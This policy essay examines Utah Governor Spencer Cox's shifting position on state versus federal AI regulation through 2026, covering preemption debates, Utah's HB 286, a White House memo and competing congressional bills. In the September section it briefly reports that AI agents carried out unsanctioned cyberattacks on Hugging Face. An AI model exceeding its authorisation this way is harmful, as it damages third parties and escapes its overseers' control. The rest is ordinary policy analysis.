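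A coalition of advocacy and industry groups made a more careful case to Congress in January 2026. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks for temporary preemption of "certain" state laws while Congress writes a national framework. Existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place in the meantime. The signatories, listed by Independent Women (2026), include Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They did not say how long the preemption should last or which state laws it should cover, and Cox's agreement would depend on both.

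Adam Thierer argued for a moratorium in testimony to a House committee, calling it "breathing space" and citing two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight. The tax law shows that Congress can pause state action to help a young industry. But Congress made that pause permanent in 2016, which shows why opponents distrust the word "temporary." The law also covered only taxes, so states remained free to protect internet users from harm.

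### Social media and the cost of waiting

Cox's argument rests on the premises that delay in regulating social media did lasting harm, that Congress is not regulating AI, that states can respond faster, and that rules to protect children leave companies free to develop their models.

Cox spoke with the most feeling about social media. At the summit he recalled telling students, around the time of the Arab Spring, that it would bring the world together. He now accused the companies of knowingly giving children eating disorders, pornography addictions, anxiety and depression, and said that many had taken their own lives, according to KSL's *Humankind reckoning* (2025). Utah was suing several of these companies at the time, so Cox was also presenting one side of ongoing litigation. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health is due to social media.

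Even if Cox is right about the harm, it does not follow that fifty sets of state rules are the remedy. For years no moratorium stopped states from regulating social media, and for most of that time they did little. Cox and Busse themselves blamed the damage on "delayed, fragmented policymaking," and supporters of a single national standard could cite the word "fragmented" in their own favor. Cox's best reply may be Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Congress wrote it when the industry was young, and it still limits what states can do now that the industry has matured. A long federal freeze on AI laws could also outlast the reasons for it.

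The R Street coalition responds that a pause would not leave AI unregulated, because general laws would still apply. Casey Mock, a Duke University lecturer who opposes the December order, agrees that states have other tools. His essay, republished by the National Education Policy Center as *Tomorrow's Mess*, lists product liability suits, insurance requirements and the power to refuse contracts to companies with unsafe chatbots. These tools weaken the claim that children would have no protection without new AI statutes. But a liability suit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and Cox's complaint about social media was that governments acted too late.

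### Whether Congress was failing to act

In December 2025, Cox was largely right about Congress, which had passed no general rules for AI. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, another Republican, complained that Congress had proposed no coherent scheme and "just wanted to block states from doing anything for 10 years." But Congress had addressed at least one AI harm that year by passing the Take It Down Act, which includes a takedown rule for fake intimate images. It also considered preemption twice in 2025 and rejected it both times, deciding in the states' favor.

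Cox based part of his case for state action on Congress's failure to act, and that premise has weakened since. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules for AI and preempt state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The draft protects no one unless it is enacted, so states could still say that they were filling a gap. But a serious federal statute would remove that part of Cox's case.

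Fiefia made the argument about speed more directly than Cox did, telling reporters that Congress cannot move as quickly as states. Utah is a good example because it narrowed its first AI law after about a year. Colorado's record is less favorable, since it passed a sweeping law and then repealed the rules. One could call both cases experiments that the states corrected, which is what the governors meant by "laboratories of democracy." But a failed experiment also burdens companies in other states.

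### Start-ups and the reach of large states

The R Street coalition says that state AI rules are often broad, vague and inconsistent, and that large firms can afford to comply with them while start-ups cannot. This should worry Cox more than most governors, because he told the summit that the country needs "thousands" of AI companies and must not end up with five. A start-up that sells nationwide may have to read fifty state laws, even if each is as modest as Utah's.

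The coalition gives no estimate of these costs, and the companies that have spoken up in Utah do not complain of them. Nate Sanders, an executive at SchoolAI, a Utah company that makes chatbots for schools across the country, told FOX 13 News that it had not felt any "overreaching impact" from the state. SchoolAI's support, along with ElizaChat's, fits Cox's claim that AI firms like Utah's approach. But Sanders was praising only Utah's rules, while the objection is to the combined effect of many states' rules.

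The coalition also warns that a few states could set "de facto national standards." A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California requires a safety protocol, the company will probably follow it everywhere. People in Utah then live with a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out. Rules on how AI is used spread less easily, because a company can show a notice only to customers in Utah.

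This objection is the hardest to answer for anyone defending unlimited state power, and Cox had partly conceded it in June when he asked Congress to prevent "the bad kind" of regulation. His reasoning fits a federal law that preempts state rules on AI development but leaves rules on its use to the states. It fits less well with the letter in which the governors asked Congress to protect state authority over AI, without distinguishing development from use.

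### Competition with China

Trump said "there's only going to be one winner" in the race with China, and that China has the advantage of being unified. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a similar case for the moratorium in June, writing that a single standard would let American companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians."

Cox disputed that child-safety rules would lose the AI race, though he did not dispute that there is one. In the National Review op-ed, he and his co-authors wrote that guardrails "do not slow innovation" and can speed it up if governments design them well. Cullimore's reason was that companies develop therapy chatbots with more confidence when they know they are within the law. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* argues that the order "puts the cart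 before the horse" by attacking state laws before a federal framework exists, and that this is not what the public and many lawmakers want.

Neither side has much evidence. Trump and Lutnick did not name an American model that a state law had delayed. Utah had more growth in technology jobs than any other state in 2025, according to *About the Initiative*, from Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative. But the state's AI laws were new and light, so they can hardly explain the growth. At most, the growth suggests that rules this modest do not drive companies away.

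### Children, and the order's exception

Cox's remaining premise is that government can protect children without telling companies how to develop AI. He told the summit that once a company uses its tools to give a child "a sexualized chat bot," the matter becomes the government's business. This distinction between developing AI and using it is useful, but it blurs in practice because a rule about use can force a developer to change its product. To keep its chatbot from flirting with a 13-year-old, for example, a company may have to retrain the model, filter its output or check users' ages.

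Defenders of the order could answer that the administration was already willing to grant what Cox wanted, because Sacks said at the signing that state child safety laws would be exempt. Stanford CIS (2025), in a post otherwise hostile to the order, said it apparently told federal officials not to bother states over AI-generated child sexual abuse material or online child safety more broadly. Cullimore said the exception "seriously decreases my concerns."

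Mock disputes that reading, and the order's text supports the objection, because the exception covers only the advisers' recommendation to Congress. After talking to governors' offices, Mock also wrote that Sacks seemed to be deliberately misleading Republican governors on this point. That is an opponent's secondhand account, and an honest but overly generous reading of the order would also explain those conversations.

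Even a binding exception for child safety would have left much of Utah's AI law open to preemption. The state's disclosure rules and its limits on mental health chatbots protect adults as well as children, so a company could argue that they are not child-safety laws. Because Cox spoke mostly about children in 2025, his case was weakest for the general consumer protections that made up most of what Utah had enacted.

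## How the position fared in 2026

In January 2026, Representative Doug Fiefia, who had written the Utah legislators' letter against the moratorium, introduced HB 286, which did not fit neatly into Cox's distinction between developing AI and using it. The bill would have protected children, but partly by regulating the developers of frontier AI. The White House opposed it, and the legislature did not pass it. By September, Cox himself was asking Congress for rules on how companies develop the most advanced models.

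### What HB 286 would have required

The bill covered companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a weapons attack or a major cyberattack. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

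The Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group that tracks state bills, summarizes the remaining duties. A large developer would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new or significantly updated model. It would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, or 24 hours to notify law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent danger. Employees could have raised concerns anonymously inside the company, and anyone punished for speaking up could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

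KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Fiefia was inspired by the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. But much of the bill had little to do with children. PYMNTS compares it with New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to disclose their risk assessments and plans for reducing the risks.

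Cox had said that government should not tell companies how to develop AI. On a fair but narrow reading of his words, HB 286 would not have done so, because each company would have chosen its own safety methods and only had to publish them. But a duty to assess and document risks before every release is a rule about development, and a company that must publish its methods has a reason to change the ones that look bad. The child protection plan is easier to defend on Cox's terms, since it depended on who was likely to use the chatbot.

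### The White House memo and the bill's failure

On 27 January, the Utah House's economic development committee voted eight to none, with two members not voting, to recommend a substitute version of the bill (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with the states, sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo had no legal force, and the December 2025 order did not directly cover the bill, because it directs officials to identify state laws, not pending bills. Cullimore was still a promising recipient, because he had been open to federal conditions on "foundational regulation," and HB 286 came closer to that description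 than anything Utah had enacted.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that reason hard to believe. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. This is a good reason to question Sacks's consistency, but it does not show that the bill was harmless.

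Sources disagree about where HB 286 failed. Broadband Breakfast writes that it died in the Senate, but the legislature's action history, which the Better Utah Institute reproduces, shows no Senate stage. The bill reached the House floor calendar on 5 February. Representatives then "circled" it, or put it on hold, and on 3 March it went back to the House Rules Committee. BillTrack50 (2026) gives the last action as 6 March, when the House filed it with the bills that had not passed. The confusion may come from HB 438, Fiefia's companion chatbot bill. That bill passed the House 68 to 1 and failed in the Senate on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute.

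The timing also complicates the claim that the White House killed HB 286. KUER reports that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February, about a week before the memo. But Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* quotes Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, as saying that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." Both accounts could be right if the House had paused the bill for its own reasons and the memo then discouraged members from taking it up again. The failure of HB 438 suggests that some legislators had doubts of their own, because that bill would have regulated chatbot companies, and Cox considered such regulation the state's business.

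Other Republicans took the memo as a warning. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to pressure legislators in Utah and elsewhere, Axios reported. Fiefia was more conciliatory in public, calling the memo the start of a dialogue. On 23 June Fiefia beat sitting state senator Dan McCay in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and is now senator-elect. The quarrel with the White House evidently did not ruin Fiefia's standing with Republican voters in one Utah district, although the result does not show that they were voting on AI.

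### Cox's reply in February

A week after the memo, on 19 February, Cox spoke at Politico's governors' summit in Washington. KUER quotes him as saying "regulation should be left to the states." Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026) reports that he supported the administration's general approach to AI and saw no problem with a company developing its model to compete with China. But he said that "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," he would get involved, and "the Supreme Court is going to back me up on that."

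The prediction is reasonable for that example. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages, so it accepts that states may burden some adult speech to keep sexual material from minors. A broader chatbot law would be less likely to survive a challenge. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and companies would cite that case against limits on chatbots that are manipulative or upsetting but not sexual.

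The Court would also be little help to Cox against Congress, because it would have to apply a valid federal statute that preempted Utah's chatbot rules. His prediction is therefore a better answer to an executive order than to the federal legislation the order calls for.

Cox is not known to have endorsed HB 286, at the summit or anywhere else. KUER presents his remarks as a response to the memo but does not quote him supporting the bill. His example concerned a product sold to children, and he did not mention a plan for catastrophic risks in these remarks. The bill never left the House, so he did not have to decide whether to sign it and could object to White House interference without taking a side on the development rules that had provoked it.

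### The open letter of September

In May, Cox was still talking mainly about competition. According to KSL's *Beyond data centers*, he warned that Americans had not woken up to the technological contest with China and said they needed to build AI infrastructure as fast as the country used to build.

Cox's emphasis changed after AI agents carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-September the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a global slowdown. On 13 September Cox told CBS's *Face the Nation* that the federal government should play "a much bigger role" and that he was embarrassed by Congress. He said the possibility of "an existential event" was growing much faster than anyone had projected, and added, "I think our thinking on this is kind of moving for sure" (CBS News, *Utah governor on AI, mail-in ballots, gas prices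 and national debt*, 2026). He ruled out "shutting things down" and said his staff had just contacted members of Utah's congressional delegation who shared his concerns.

The next day Cox published an open letter and called on Congress to establish "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI." KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* lists what he wanted in it:

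- mandatory reporting of safety incidents
- protection for employees who raise concerns
- independent evaluations of the most advanced models
- a block on selling China the components it needs for AI

He also urged the leading AI companies to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability" and asked leaders in other states to promote pro-human AI.

Fiefia's HB 286 had contained the first two items. The third goes further than the bill, which would have required developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. Seven months earlier, Cox had declined, at least in public, to endorse those duties as Utah law. Now he was asking Congress to impose similar ones on the whole country. Export controls are a federal matter in any case, and his position on them was closer to Toscano's than to Sacks's.

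Trump took the opposite view the same day, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He also called concerns about AI a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). In 2025 Trump and Cox had disagreed mostly about which government should make the rules, but now they also disagreed about whether frontier AI needed new ones.

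Press reports of the letter do not mention any request to preempt state laws. The most direct evidence on this point is a short item from a local radio station, *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework* (Huntsman, 2026), which reports that Cox said his framework should be the "national floor" and not a ceiling. With a floor, Congress sets minimum duties and each state may add to them. A coalition letter to the Senate, published two days later by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also asks Congress to set "a strong floor" while preserving states' right to regulate further.

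Two quoted words in a brief report are not enough to show how much Cox would let states add. A floor also fits poorly with a "consistent" framework, because only the minimum would be the same in every state. A company could meet the federal standard and still face stricter rules in California, the outcome supporters of preemption most want to avoid.

### Whether Cox reversed himself

There is a good case that Cox changed his position. In 2025 he signed the governors' letter, warned of "federal incursion" and said that government should not tell companies how to develop AI. By September 2026 he wanted federal law to require developers to report incidents and submit to outside evaluation. He also said that his thinking was "moving."

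The argument that Cox's position stayed the same relies on his other statements from 2025. He hoped that Congress would block "the bad kind" of state regulation, and he called a strong national framework essential in his National Review op-ed. Some other Utah critics of preemption also wanted a federal law. Fiefia told KSL in December 2025 that he supported "a singular national framework," provided Congress debated and passed it.

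Cox's position changed little on which government should act, and more on whether any government should regulate AI development. He had long been willing to let Congress handle development, and he did not offer to give up Utah's rules on use. The usual argument for state action is also weaker for development than for use. Utah can punish a company that sells a harmful chatbot to a child in Utah, but it has little control over a model that a company trains elsewhere and loses control of.

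In November Cox endorsed a clearer version of this division. Sloan's *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026) reports that Maryland Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, had announced the group in October. Cox became one of its four leaders. On 22 November the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced the group's principles, which were meant partly to inform the incoming Congress. Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026) reports that under these principles the federal government would address national and international risks as companies develop AI, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. The governors also wanted independent safety reviews of advanced models, and federal and state rules that do not duplicate or contradict each other.

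This is the closest Cox has come to endorsing a formal split between development and use. But two Republicans and two Democrats wrote the text jointly, so it is better evidence of what he could accept than of what he would have written alone. The governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and said they would judge any attempt against their association's existing principles of federalism. They did not say that a federal law on development must leave room for stricter state laws.

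Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, criticizes the four governors for demanding a say even though they acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The admission is awkward, but it applies to Congress too. It is a better reason for writing rules that can be revised quickly than for excluding either the states or Congress.

### How the federal bills would divide the work

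The proposals in Congress differ on which state AI laws they would preempt. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states for three years from passing laws aimed at model development but let them regulate use. Obernolte said in November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan bill by the end of the year.

The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, but would preserve state rules that protect minors. Trahan's revised version of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand.

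By early December two other proposals were competing with Trahan's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both go beyond the independent evaluations Cox had requested. None of the three was law as of 4 December.

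| Federal proposal | State rules on development | State rules on use | Effect on a state law like HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Barred for three years | Allowed | Would block most of it |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Barred on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules protecting minors preserved | Would block its core, but probably not the child protection plans |
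| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | More protective laws stand | More protective laws stand | Would probably leave it in force |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger laws stand | Stronger laws stand | Would probably leave it in force |

Cox's position can be described in two ways that sound alike but lead to different votes in Congress. If he wants Congress to govern development and states to govern use, the June draft and the original FRONTIER Act both provide nearly all of that. If he wants a federal floor, he should object to both and prefer the later bills.

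The June draft also depends on courts being able to tell development from use. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter of 16 June that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court." Utah has reason to take the warning seriously, because the state could defend HB 276's provenance requirement as a rule about a product's output, while a developer could call it a rule about how to build the system. HB 452's limits on therapy chatbots are safer because they mostly govern use.

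The White House's legislative framework also leaves the status of some of Utah's AI rules unclear. It would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," but spare states' traditional power to enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, the National Law Review reports. Utah's rule against blaming AI for a consumer violation would fit easily within that exception. It is less clear whether the exception would cover the state's disclosure rules, because they apply only to AI.

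Cox has not publicly taken a position on the June draft, the FRONTIER Act or the two other bills, as far as press coverage shows. He could cite the governors' principles to support a federal law on frontier development, or his reported remark about a floor to oppose one that stops Utah from going further. He has not said whether he would accept strong federal rules if Congress required states to give up their own in exchange.
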